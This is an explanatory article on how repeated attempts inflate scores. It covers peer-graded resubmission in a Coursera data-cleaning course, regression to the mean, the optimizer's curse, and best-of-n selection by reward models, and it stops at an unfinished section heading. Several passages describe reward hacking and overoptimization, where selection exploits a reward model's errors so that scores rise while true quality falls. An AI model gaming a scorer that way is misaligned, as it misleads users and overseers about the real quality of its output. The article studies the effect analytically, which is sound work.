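# Score inflation from repeated attempts: resubmission to noisy peer graders and best-of-n selection by reward models

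## What a score measures, and how selection enters

Score inflation from repeated attempts is a rise in a grade that comes from trying more often and keeping the best result, without a matching improvement in the work. Wang, Jager and colleagues (2021), in *Linking open source code commits and MOOC grades*, studied an online data-analysis course in which students graded each other's programming projects and could resubmit their own. Students who received more than one grade usually ended with a higher one. Some of them had not changed their code between submissions, and their grades rose almost as much as those of students who had.

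In many systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, the model writes several answers to one question, a second program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Like resubmission to peer graders, this process selects the highest of several imperfect scores.

### Score, quality and error

Write the score of a piece of work as

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality, the thing the score should measure, and E is the error. A project that deserves 30 points and gets 34 has Q = 30 and E = 4. If it gets 27, E = −3.

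The mean of a set of scores is their ordinary average. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the mean (to be exact, the square root of the average squared distance). It is small for grades of 28, 30 and 32, and large for grades of 10, 30 and 50. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the paired numbers fit a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

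Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has long used almost the same equation. Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, write a test score as a "true score" plus a random error. Classical test theory defines the true score as the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test under identical circumstances, so the errors average out to zero by definition. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* explains that this definition freed the theory from treating the true score as a Platonic entity that a test estimates well or badly. But the true score differs from Q because it includes any mistake a grader makes every time. If every grader gives two extra points for a long description file, those points are part of the classical true score, whereas in the notation above they belong to E.

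The difference matters for a common check on graders, measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows that errors shared between the two occasions raise the correlation and can make a poor measure look reliable. Two gradings may therefore agree because they contain the same mistake.

Nobody observes Q directly, so experiments need a trusted stand-in, such as an answer key, expert ratings or a stronger scoring model, and their results are only as reliable as that stand-in.

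### Peers as graders

Peer grading is a way to mark open-ended work in courses with too many students for the staff to mark it all, often called massive open online courses (MOOCs). In *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013) describe an early and much-copied version that they ran in a design course on Coursera. Each assignment had a rubric that described poor, adequate and excellent work on each criterion. Students first practised on submissions that the staff had already graded, and moved on once their own grades came close or after five tries. Each student then graded five randomly chosen, anonymous submissions. One of the five was a staff-graded piece that served as a hidden check on accuracy, so at least four classmates graded every submission. The student received the median of the classmates' grades, or their own self-assessment if it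 was higher by less than 5%.

Peer grades and staff grades in this course had a correlation of 0.73, which is fairly strong but still allows large errors on individual submissions. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) analysed 63,199 peer grades from two runs of the course. They repeatedly drew four peer grades at random for a submission that many students had graded, took the median, and compared it with a reference grade. The typical error was about 8 percentage points in the first run and 6.4 in the second. The largest error in the first run was a grade 43 points too low.

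Their statistical model splits a grader's error into a bias, which is the grader's personal tendency to mark high or low, and random scatter around that bias, which is wider for some graders than for others. The biases were partly stable, with a correlation of 0.33 from one assignment to the next. Piech and colleagues used the average grade from all the students who had graded a submission as the reference in these comparisons, rather than the staff's grade, because they attributed most disagreements between staff and students to ambiguities in the rubric. This average is a defensible stand-in for Q, but a mistake shared by most of the students would be counted as quality.

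The course with the unchanged code had slightly different rules. Coursera sent each submission to several randomly chosen peers and averaged their grades. Students could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline, and each project's highest grade counted. Keeping the highest grade introduces selection, because students who draw harsh graders can try again without risking a lower grade, and they keep any high grade that generous graders give them.

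### Learned graders

A reward model does a similar job for machine-written text. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual way to build one. First, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred that answer. Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers because most people can choose between two texts more easily than they can write a perfect one.

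Developers then take an existing language model, remove its final layer, which produces words, and put in a layer that produces a single number, r. They adjust the whole model until its numbers fit the human choices as well as possible, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons. If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the human choices equally well. A reward-model score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. The reward model is trained on a limited number of human choices, which are noisy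 and differ from person to person, so r is an estimate and has errors.

A language-model judge needs no such training because it is a general language model with written instructions to grade. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used a typical arrangement. Two small models each received a task, a response and a rubric with criteria such as correctness, completeness and clarity, and returned a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers ran every grading three times and used the mean.

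An AI judge's verdict on the same text can change from run to run. Part of the cause is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts flipped between runs. For one judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 13.3% at a temperature of 1 and still 2.8% at zero. Repeating the judgment helps only with this kind of variation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made a score more stable but no more accurate. Two of its judges correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, because one was far more severe.

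### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n is the simplest way to put a learned grader to work. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as a widely used method. For each question, the system goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes n answers independently. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
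2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The language model itself does not change. All of the improvement, if there is any, comes from the choice.

Suppose n is 2. The first answer deserves 7 and gets 7, while the second deserves 5 and gets 8. The system returns the second because it ranks answers by S, and a high S can come from a high Q, a high E or some of each. Picking the maximum therefore tends to select for both good work and favourable errors, in proportions that depend on how much the candidates differ in each.

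When a student in the online course resubmits an unedited project, new graders score the same work, so Q stays fixed and only E can change. In best-of-n, the same grader scores new work each time, so both Q and E vary from one candidate to the next.

### Inflation, drift and overoptimization

Inflation is the amount by which the selected work's score exceeds its true quality on the same scale, or the winner's E in the notation above. Drift is the increase in inflation as the number of attempts or candidates grows. Overoptimization is the stage at which further selection still raises the score but lowers true quality. The invented example below shows how the three differ. One candidate, taken without selection, has a score of 50 and a true quality of 50. Selecting from many candidates then raises the score to 60, with three possible outcomes for quality.

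| | Score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Many candidates, quality up by less than the score | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Many candidates, quality flat | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Many candidates, quality down | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Inflation grows in all three outcomes, so all three show drift, but only the fall in quality from 50 to 45 is overoptimization. If quality rises from 50 to 56, selection is still useful even though the score overstates the gain. Quality stays flat when, for example, a student resubmits an unedited project and gets a better grade. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell these outcomes apart, because the score is 60 in all three.

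Overoptimization means that quality falls as more candidates are added, even if it stays above that of a single attempt. For example, quality could rise from 50 with one attempt to 56 with a dozen candidates, then fall to 54 over the next hundred. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on a set of school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of the selected answers rose and then fell as n increased. Drift also occurs outside text, as in robot control, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger values of n increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. "Reward hacking" is a common name for selection or training that exploits the errors of a reward model.

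Inflation is defined for scores and true quality measured on the same scale. Course grades and staff grades already share a scale, but reward-model scores do not share a scale with any measure of true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. It shifts every reward model's scores so that unselected answers average zero, and rescales the scores to make them comparable. When the stand-in is the share of correct answers, a gap in points has no clear meaning, and one can only observe whether score and accuracy move together.

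Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true quality exists at all beyond the ranking if people only ever compare answers. They prefer to measure the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the true ranking puts the selected answer above a reference answer, with a tie counting as half. Their doubt limits what the equation S = Q + E can express for open-ended writing, but overoptimization can still occur under their measure, since the win rate can also fall while the learned score rises.

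### The question

Online courses now have a practical reason to ask whether, and under what conditions, noise raises scores when the grader is a learned model, as it does with peer graders. Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* describes a test in which a language model graded about 300,000 submissions to peer-review assignments, usually within a minute, against 15 hours for human peers. Learners with AI grades made more attempts on average. They may have done so because the AI passed fewer of them the first time, 72% against 88% with peers, rather than because they were hoping for a lucky grade. University of London's *Evidence-led course design* (2026) reports that AI-assisted grading in its own Coursera courses cut the wait for feedback, which also lets learners try again sooner.

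A reward model computes its score from the text by a fixed formula, so a student who sent it the same project ten times would get the same score each time and gain nothing. Best-of-n sends it ten different texts, each with its own error, and the highest score may well go to a text that the model overrates. A language-model judge can behave like both a noisy peer grader and a reward model, because part of its error changes between runs and part does not. How much repeated attempts inflate a score therefore depends on whether the grader's error is fresh noise, which is new at every grading, or fixed error, which stays with the work, and on how large that error is compared with the real differences in quality among the candidates.

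## The course in which grades rose without code changes

The evidence that a second grading can raise the score of unchanged work comes mainly from Getting and Cleaning Data, an introductory Johns Hopkins University course on Coursera. Wang and colleagues gathered the course's submissions and peer grades from January 2016 to November 2019 and matched them with a public record of the changes students had made to their code. One of the five researchers, Jeff Leek, teaches the course, which according to Coursera still ends with a peer-reviewed project. The study was exploratory, and the researchers looked for patterns in existing course data without starting from a hypothesis.

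### The project and its grading

For the final project, students cleaned a set of measurements from wearable devices and stored their work on GitHub, a website that keeps successive versions of files and records the time of each saved set of changes, called a commit. The project required a script in the programming language R that cleans the data, a "readme" file that explains the script, and a code book that describes the variables. Students then gave Coursera a link to their repository, the GitHub folder that holds these files.

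Peers marked the project out of 41. They gave 0, 6 or 12 points for each of three items: a valid link to scripts that perform the right analysis, the quality of the code book, and whether the script's output was a tidy data set, with one column per variable and one row per observation. They gave 0 or 4 points for the readme file, and 1 point if the work appeared to be the student's own. The steps are coarse, so choosing 12 instead of 6 on one item raises the total by 15% of the maximum.

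Accounts differ on how Coursera combined the peers' marks. Wang and colleagues describe the grade as the average across graders, whereas a Coursera help text describes it as the sum of the median marks for each part. If three peers give a code book 12, 12 and 0, the average is 8 and the median is 12, so one careless grader lowers the grade by four points if marks are averaged but has no effect on the median. According to the help text, a grade can also be based on a single peer's review. Wang and colleagues do not report how many peers' marks went into each grade, which matters because a mark from one or two people is much noisier than a median of four.

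### From 22,448 students to 505

Although the course set no limit on resubmissions, very few students ever received a second grade.

| Students who | Number |
|---|---|
| enrolled and submitted a project | 22,448 |
| also had a repository and a correctly named script that the researchers could find | 19,173 |
| also received at least one peer grade | 11,222 |
| also submitted two or more times | 8,741 |
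| also received two or more peer grades | 505 |

The number of students fell from 19,173 to 11,222 mostly because Coursera gave peer grades only to those who had paid. Those 11,222 students made 28,620 submissions, and one of them made 45.

The largest loss comes in the final step, which excludes 94% of the resubmitters because they had only one grade. Most of them were probably not reacting to a grade. Two-thirds of the resubmitters, 5,803 students, made all their submissions within five minutes and rarely changed their code in between. Peers could hardly have returned a grade in that time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first grade arrived a day after the first submission, and Coursera's help text gives 7 to 10 days as the normal wait. These students may have been checking that the form had worked. When several submissions arrived close together, Coursera usually sent only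 the last one to graders.

By contrast, all 505 students with two or more grades spread their submissions over more than an hour, and 235 of them submitted more than four times.

### The rise in grades

Of the 505 students, 466 (92%) improved their grade, 21 received the same grade again and 18 received a lower one. The 92% may be slightly too high. For students with more than four submissions, the researchers' chart of grade histories shows the highest grade after the fourth attempt rather than the last grade, and they do not say whether they counted improvements the same way.

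To see whether the rise came from better code, Wang and colleagues counted each student's commits to the three required files between the first grade and the last. They found none for 135 students and at least one for the other 370.

| Commits between first and last grade | Students | Mean first grade | Mean last grade | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 26.6 | 37.9 | 11.3 |
| One or more | 370 | 26.5 | 38.9 | 12.4 |

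Both groups started from almost the same grade and finished within a point of each other. The students without commits gained 28% of the scale, nearly as much as going from zero to full marks on a 12-point item. The p-value for the difference between the two gains was 0.25, meaning that if editing made no difference to the average gain, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

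The researchers also checked whether students whose grades rose more had edited more. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of numbers, was 0.15 between grade rise and number of commits, and 0.12 between grade rise and number of lines changed. In a second calculation, each additional 10 points of grade rise went with about 9% more commits (p = 0.03) and 22% more changed lines (p = 0.10).

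These gains are measured from the first grade to the last, so Coursera's rule of keeping the highest grade did not create them. Students' decisions about when to stop may have created them. Students who received between 37.5 and 41 tended to stop, while those who received 33 or less tended to submit one to three more times. A student's final grade is therefore likely to be good even if every grade is partly luck.

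### How much the comparison can support

The weak correlations are poor evidence of noise in the grading, because the number of changed lines does not measure improvement. A script that looks for its data in a folder on the student's own computer will fail on everyone else's, and correcting that one line could move an item from 0 to 12. Another student might rewrite 200 lines that already worked and deserve no extra points. A perfect grader would give the first student the larger rise, and the correlation between lines and points across a whole class could well be close to zero. The maximum score weakens the correlation further, because a student who starts at 36 can gain at most five points, however much they edit.

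The 135 students who made no commits are much better evidence. If they submitted the same work twice, the entire rise of 11.3 points was a change in the error E, and there is no need to judge the value of particular edits.

Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the rises were "in fact independent of actual code changes". Their test cannot establish this, because a p-value of 0.25 means only that they did not detect a difference, and a test on groups of this size could easily miss a real but modest one. Their own correlations were slightly positive, and one of the p-values was below the usual threshold of 0.05.

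The students who edited gained 1.1 points more than those who did not. Working backwards from the published p-value gives a rough 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) of −0.8 to 3.0 points. The data are therefore consistent with editing adding nothing on average, or as much as three points. Even three points would be too little to explain most of the rise, since the editing students gained 12.4.

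The 41-point maximum grade could still hide some of the value of editing in this comparison. The students who edited finished at 38.9 on average, so their grades could have been only slightly higher even if their projects had become much better than the others.

The other is that the students chose whether to edit. Those who recognised a mistake had a reason to fix it, while those who thought the graders had overlooked a good code book had a reason to send the same project again. The group without commits may therefore contain many sound projects that happened to get harsh or careless graders. For those students, the second grade would often be closer to the truth than the first. A student chosen at random and told to resubmit without changes would then gain less than 11.3 points, but we can't tell from the study how much less.

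### Improvements that the commit count misses

The argument from the 135 students holds only if they resubmitted the same work, which a lack of commits does not guarantee. In a student's public copy of the assignment, *Getting and Cleaning Data Course Project repo JHBPSH date created 51224*, the instructions are to upload the tidy data set as a text file, separately from the link to the repository. A student who forgot the upload or sent a faulty file could correct this on the Coursera form without making a commit. Even a commit that added the new data file to GitHub would not have been counted, because Wang and colleagues followed only the script, the readme file and the code book.

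The copy seems to date from 2024, after the study period, but the upload was probably part of the project from the start. In a Coursera review from February 2016, a learner complained that peers could not tell by looking at the submitted data set whether the student had done everything right, and said that software should check it.

The tidy data set was worth at most 12 points, so new uploads could account for the full 11.3-point rise on their own only if they took about 94% of the 135 students from zero to full marks on that item. Some students may have gained points this way, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

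A corrected link could matter more. A grader who cannot open the repository sees no script, code book or readme file, which are worth 28 points together. If 40% of the group had replaced a useless link with a working one, that alone would have raised the average grade by about 11 points. This is less likely because the researchers dropped 3,275 students from the study, including those with missing links and those whose repositories no longer existed. But a student who first pasted the address of the wrong repository and later the right one could have remained in the sample.

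Copying is another possible explanation. *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale*, an article on the course review site Class Central, points out that students can see other people's assignments once they have submitted their own. They can then resubmit a copy. A student who did this by replacing the link might also show no commits, and the new submission would deserve a higher grade on every item except the one for original work.

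Wang and colleagues counted commits between the two grades rather than between the two submissions. Suppose a student submits on Monday and a peer reads the project that evening. On Tuesday the student fixes the script and resubmits. The first grade arrives on Wednesday and the second on Friday. Because the fix came before the first grade, the student is counted as having made no commits, even though the second set of graders saw better work than the first.

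The opposite mistake can happen when a student edits the project after the last grader has read it but before Coursera releases the grade. The student is then counted as having changed the code, although no grader saw the change. Counting changes between submissions would not have solved the problem, because a GitHub link normally opens the current version of a repository, so a peer who grades the first submission late may already see the corrections meant for the second. The right comparison would use the version each grader opened, which neither the grade times nor the submission times identify. The researchers' method works well for students who waited for a disappointing grade before doing anything, since any edits would fall between the two grades.

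The 135 therefore probably include some students whose submissions had improved. Wang and colleagues could have estimated how many by comparing the links and uploaded files from the two submissions, or by checking which items had gained points. A higher score only on the tidy data set would suggest a new upload. Higher scores on the code book and the readme file, in a repository that had not changed, would be hard to explain except by the graders.

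### Who received a second grade

The 505 students are 6% of those who resubmitted and 4.5% of those with any grade. They are also an unusual group, presumably made up mostly of people whose first grade was too low for them. Coursera courses are pass/fail, according to *Coursera*, a set of notes on the platform's grading by Open edX, the project behind a rival platform. A student who has passed therefore gains little from another attempt, and most students pass peer-graded work the first time, according to the later figures from Coursera. One learner wrote in a November 2017 Coursera review that passing this project had taken two tries.

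Wang and colleagues do not give the project's passing mark. Students may not have known it either. A writer for Class Central, describing other Coursera assignments, saw the passing score only after failing. The point at which students in this course tended to stop would fit a passing mark in the thirties, but it would also fit students wanting nearly full marks. This affects how to read the first grades, because if most of the 505 had failed, their average of about 26.5 comes from the lower part of the distribution, where projects with unlucky grades are more common than in the class as a whole.

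For the same reason, the study does not show that peer grades in this course were widely inflated. All 505 students together gained an average of about 12 points, which raises the average for the 11,222 students with a grade by a little more than half a point out of 41. Most of the other students never had a second grade to choose from.

### Graders who mark the same program twice

A direct test, in which graders unknowingly mark identical work twice, would strengthen the case for noise. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments*. They asked 28 people to grade two batches of introductory programming assignments on correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. One assignment appeared in both batches.

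Only two of the 28 graders gave the repeated assignment the same grades both times. One of them had noticed the repetition and failed both copies as plagiarism, and the other was among the 22 who did not notice. Requiring identical grades is a strict test, since a small change on any one of the four criteria is enough to fail it, so the size of the changes is more informative. On the study's grading scale, the two grades for correctness differed by 1.79 on average, and the differences on the other three criteria were below 1.6.

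Messer and colleagues also measured how well graders agreed with each other about the same assignments. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values were about 0.2 or lower, even though all the graders used the same rubric. When a student resubmits in an online course, the grade can vary both because the new graders differ from the old ones and because each grader is inconsistent from one occasion to the next.

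Each grader in the experiment saw only one repeated assignment, so the results don't show whether some people are much steadier than others. The graders also had more practice by the time they reached the second copy, so part of the difference may come from a gradual change in their standards. But the assignment was certainly identical both times, which the GitHub records cannot guarantee.

Peers in online courses also have reason to grade erratically. A student on Coursera must review a set number of classmates' submissions before receiving a grade. Class Central reports that some students therefore score submissions without looking at them, so even a blank submission may pass. The writer who had not known the passing score also submitted a blank assignment, and two peers gave it different scores. These are anecdotes, but a second set of graders could easily undo errors of this kind.

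It is less clear whether noise of the usual size could produce the data-cleaning course's rise of 11.3 points, which amounts to 28 percentage points. In the first run of the design course that Piech and colleagues analysed, 81% of the medians of four peer grades fell within 10 percentage points of the reference grade. Errors as large as 28 points do occur. By one estimate that Piech and colleagues cite, 43% of submissions in the design course received a grade more than 10 points away from the staff's, and some were as much as 70 points away. But some of that disagreement was common to most of a submission's student graders, so sending the work to new students would not have removed it.

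If graders were equally noisy in both courses, ordinary bad luck would not fully explain an average rise of 28 percentage points. The 135 students' first grades would have to be exceptionally unlucky, or some projects would have to have undetected improvements. Graders may also have been noisier in the data-cleaning course, where a single decision between 0 and 12 moved a grader's total by 29% of the scale and a grade could rest on very few reviews. The published averages do not separate these explanations, and more than one may apply.

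Repeating the study with records of each grader's marks could settle much of this. Wang and colleagues wanted to check their observation in other courses with peer-graded programming projects, but no such replication appears to have followed. Their paper has remained a preprint since April 2021, while the one by Messer and colleagues was published in *ACM Transactions on Computing Education* in 2025, according to a notice from SIGCSE, an association for computing educators.

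## How noise alone makes scores rise

Imagine a thousand students who hand in equally good projects and, a week later, hand in the same files again. New peers grade the projects each time. Each grade is

S_i = Q + E_i

where Q stays the same and the errors E_i are fresh noise, independent from one grading to the next. Suppose that Q is 35, that the errors average zero, and that their standard deviation, written σ, is 8 points.

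The first and second grades then both average about 35, with noise spreading them around that average. About half of the students get a higher grade the second time, and half get a lower one. A third or tenth round would also average about 35, because the equation doesn't depend on how many times peers have graded the project.

The average rises only if something favours high grades over low ones. An online course does this if it records each student's highest grade. Students do it if they resubmit only after a low grade, or if they stop once they have a high one. If the errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), the size of each effect can be calculated from σ. The calculations below first ignore the course's maximum grade of 41, then include it.

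### Recording the highest grade

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. Two grades for the same project average 35 in the long run, so keeping the higher one raises the expected grade by half the expected distance. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and a normal variable centred on zero lies 0.80 standard deviations from zero on average. The expected distance is therefore 0.80 × 1.41σ = 1.13σ, and half of that is 0.56σ. With σ = 8, a second grade adds 4.5 points to the average recorded grade, although no project has improved.

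For n grades, let Φ(x) be the chance that a single error lies below x standard deviations. All n errors lie below x with probability Φ(x)^n, which gives the distribution of the largest error. Its average in standard deviations, m_n, is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables (normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The expected recorded grade is

E[highest of n] = Q + σ m_n

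| Grades received (n) | Expected maximum (m_n) | Expected gain if σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 14.1 |

Each doubling of the number of grades raises the expected highest grade by less than the one before, and even a hundred grades would put it only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. This slow growth depends on the grading errors following a bell curve. If a few graders make enormous errors, as careless peers sometimes do, the highest grade can keep rising for longer.

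The same formula applies to auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item most. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of ten bidders, one of whom knows exactly what the item is worth. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if one of ten peer grades were exactly right, it would be the one recorded only about once in 500 times.

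Students who take the SAT, an American college admission test, face a similar rule. Vigdor and Clotfelter (2003), in *Retaking the SAT*, modelled the choice to retake it as a search problem and found that counting only the highest score gives applicants a large incentive to try again. In The American Prospect's *College Try*, Vigdor explained that the incentive exists because scores fluctuate, so an applicant who keeps retaking the test will eventually get a score that overstates their ability.

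Many colleges go further and add up an applicant's best section scores from different sittings. With two equally noisy sections, this inflates the total about 1.4 times as much as keeping the best single total, because the lucky mathematics score and the lucky reading score don't have to come from the same sitting. But some of the rise in SAT scores is real, since students can learn or get used to the test between sittings.

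### Resubmitting after a low grade

Now suppose that only students with a grade below 33 resubmit. In the example, about 40% of first grades fall below that level. All the projects deserve 35, so every one of these students was unlucky by more than 2 points. For a cut-off c, their average first grade is

E[S₁ | S₁ < c] = Q − σ φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − Q) / σ

and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Here z is −0.25, φ(z) is 0.387 and Φ(z) is 0.401. The average first grade of the resubmitters is therefore 35 − 8 × 0.964, or about 27.3.

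Their second grades come from new peers who don't know the first grades, so the second grades average 35. The group gains 7.7 points on average even though the work hasn't changed.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide in an epidemiology journal, explains that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only people selected by their first measurement. A doctor who measures blood pressure again only in patients with high readings will usually see the average fall, even if nobody was treated. Students who resubmit after a low grade select themselves in the same way.

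Regression to the mean describes averages, and some resubmitters do worse the second time, about one in five in this example. If the course records the higher of the two grades, those students keep their first grade, and the average recorded grade is 36 instead of 35.

### Stopping after a high grade

Students who are free to resubmit may continue until they are satisfied. Suppose that everyone in the example resubmits until they get at least 33. Their last grade then always comes from the upper part of the distribution, and its average is

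Q + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) = 35 + 8 × 0.387 / 0.599 ≈ 40.2

The average rise from first grade to last is now 12.9 points, of which 7.7 come from first grades that were too low and 5.2 from last grades that were too high.

People seem to aim for such targets. *SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (2019) found that students whose first SAT score was just below a multiple of 100 were more likely to retake the test than those at or just above it. The difference was one percentage point on average and 12 points at the highest multiple. Students who score 1,390 and 1,400 have almost the same ability, so the round number itself affects who retakes the test.

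Choosing when to stop resubmitting does not change the average of all the grades peers give. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) starts from a classical result on stopping. If independent errors average zero, their sum up to the stopping point also averages zero, provided the stopping rule depends only on the errors so far and the expected number of errors is finite.

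In the example, each student receives an average of 0.67 grades below 33 before receiving one of 33 or more. The grades below 33 are on average 7.7 points too low, and the final grade is on average 5.2 points too high. These errors cancel, so the average of all the grades is still 35. Averaging each student's grades first and then taking the mean across students would still give a result about 2 points too high, because students who are lucky on their first attempt stop with a single high grade.

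Regression to the mean and stopping after a good grade may both have contributed to the gain from first to last grade that Wang and colleagues measured. The rule that the highest grade counts inflates only the grade on the student's record. It adds nothing further for students who stop at their first good grade, since their last grade is already their highest, but it raises the recorded grade of those who resubmit and do worse.

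Of the students with two or more grades, 8% finished no higher than they began, so not every student in the course held out for a better grade. If all of them had resubmitted only after a grade below 33 and stopped only at 33 or above, each student's last grade would have been higher than their first.

### How much noise the course's rise requires

The average grade of the 135 students who made no commits rose 11.3 points, from 26.6 to 37.9. In the example, getting one more grade after a low one raises the grade by 7.7 points on average, and continuing until a grade reaches 33 raises it by 12.9, to an average of 40.2. That average is too high partly because the example leaves out the maximum grade of 41. Capping grades at 41 lowers the average to 38.4 and the rise to 11.1 points, very close to the 11.3 in the course.

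This agreement shows that noise could have produced the whole rise, but it is only weak evidence that noise did, because some other values for the noise and the true level would fit equally well and others would fit badly. The table varies only the noise, keeping the true level at 35, the resubmission limit at 33 and the maximum at 41.

| Noise (σ) | Average first grade of resubmitters | Average after one more grading | Average last grade if they continue until 33 | Rise from first to last |
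|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 38.4 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 24.1 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 15.0 |

A standard deviation of 3.3 points corresponds to the typical error of 8 percentage points that Piech and colleagues found in the first run of the design course, where each grade was the median of four peers' scores. With noise of that size, selection explains only about half of the rise. The other six points would have to come from something else, such as a corrected link or a newly uploaded data set.

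A single peer's grade would be noisier than the median. If the four peers' errors were independent and normal, one peer's error would have a standard deviation of about 6 points on the course's scale, nearly twice the median's. The model then gives a rise of 8.9 points. Producing the full rise would take a standard deviation of about 8 points, almost a fifth of the scale. That is large, but perhaps possible with a rubric on which one grader's choice between 0 and 12 moves the total so much.

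Less noise is enough if the resubmitters were a more extreme group. In the example, 40% of students fall below 33 and resubmit, but in the course only 4.5% of the students with a grade received a second one. If all the projects were equally good and these students had the unluckiest first grades, they would start on average about 2.1 standard deviations below their true level, compared with about one for the resubmitters in the example.

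If the true level were about 39 and students resubmitted when they scored below 29, then noise of about 6 points, the amount expected from a single peer, would reproduce both averages, 26.6 and 37.9. The assumption is generous, because many students with unlucky grades probably never tried again, and some of those who did had weaker projects, whose second grades would tend to stay low.

Noise alone would probably raise scores by less than 11.3 points if four peers graded each submission, but it could come close with only one or two. Knowing the number of peers per grade, which was not reported, would help more in estimating the effect of noise than a more detailed analysis of the code.

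The maximum grade also limits how much repeated attempts can raise the recorded grade. With a true level of 35, noise of 8 and grades capped at 41, a single grade averages 34.0 and the better of two averages 37.5. The gain is 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 without the cap, and further attempts can't raise the total gain above 7. The Fordham Institute's *Would encouraging more students to retake the SAT narrow college-enrollment gaps?* reports a similar pattern on the SAT, where students with high scores gain less from retaking, partly because of the maximum score.

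If a project deserves the maximum grade of 41, graders can only err downwards, and with the same noise a single grade averages 37.8. Each further attempt brings the highest grade closer to 41, so recording that grade corrects an underestimate and causes no inflation. Some of the 135 students may have been in this position.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value has the same effect as keeping the best of several grades. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about decision analysis. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate.

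The argument takes three steps. The chosen option's estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of the option that is truly best, or the managers would have chosen the other one. The estimate of the truly best option equals its true value on average, because it is unbiased. And the true value of the best option is at least as high as that of the chosen one. So

average estimate of the chosen option ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option

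The argument does not depend on a bell curve, equal noise or independent errors. If the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate may well be the best choice available, but the managers should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

Repeated grades for one unchanged project are the extreme case, in which all the options have the same true value and only error makes one estimate higher than the others. With three such options and a noise standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment (the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value) is 0.85, the expected maximum of three standard normals. If the true values differ, the option with the highest estimate is often the best one, and the expected disappointment is smaller.

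As the options get further apart, the expected disappointment shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. In a correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.21, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate happens to be high.

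The effect can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied methods that use past data to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data in which no method could do better than random placement. A standard evaluation, which uses a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere, still reported employment gains of about 60%. They also reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, which had published Smith and Winkler's warning, and found that 53 evaluated their gains with a predictive model.

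Bastani and colleagues show that a false gain can remain even if researchers use separate data to choose the placements and to evaluate them. The separate data removes the optimism that comes from luck in the first dataset, but the two predictive models can still share systematic errors.

### Resubmitting a paper until a conference accepts it

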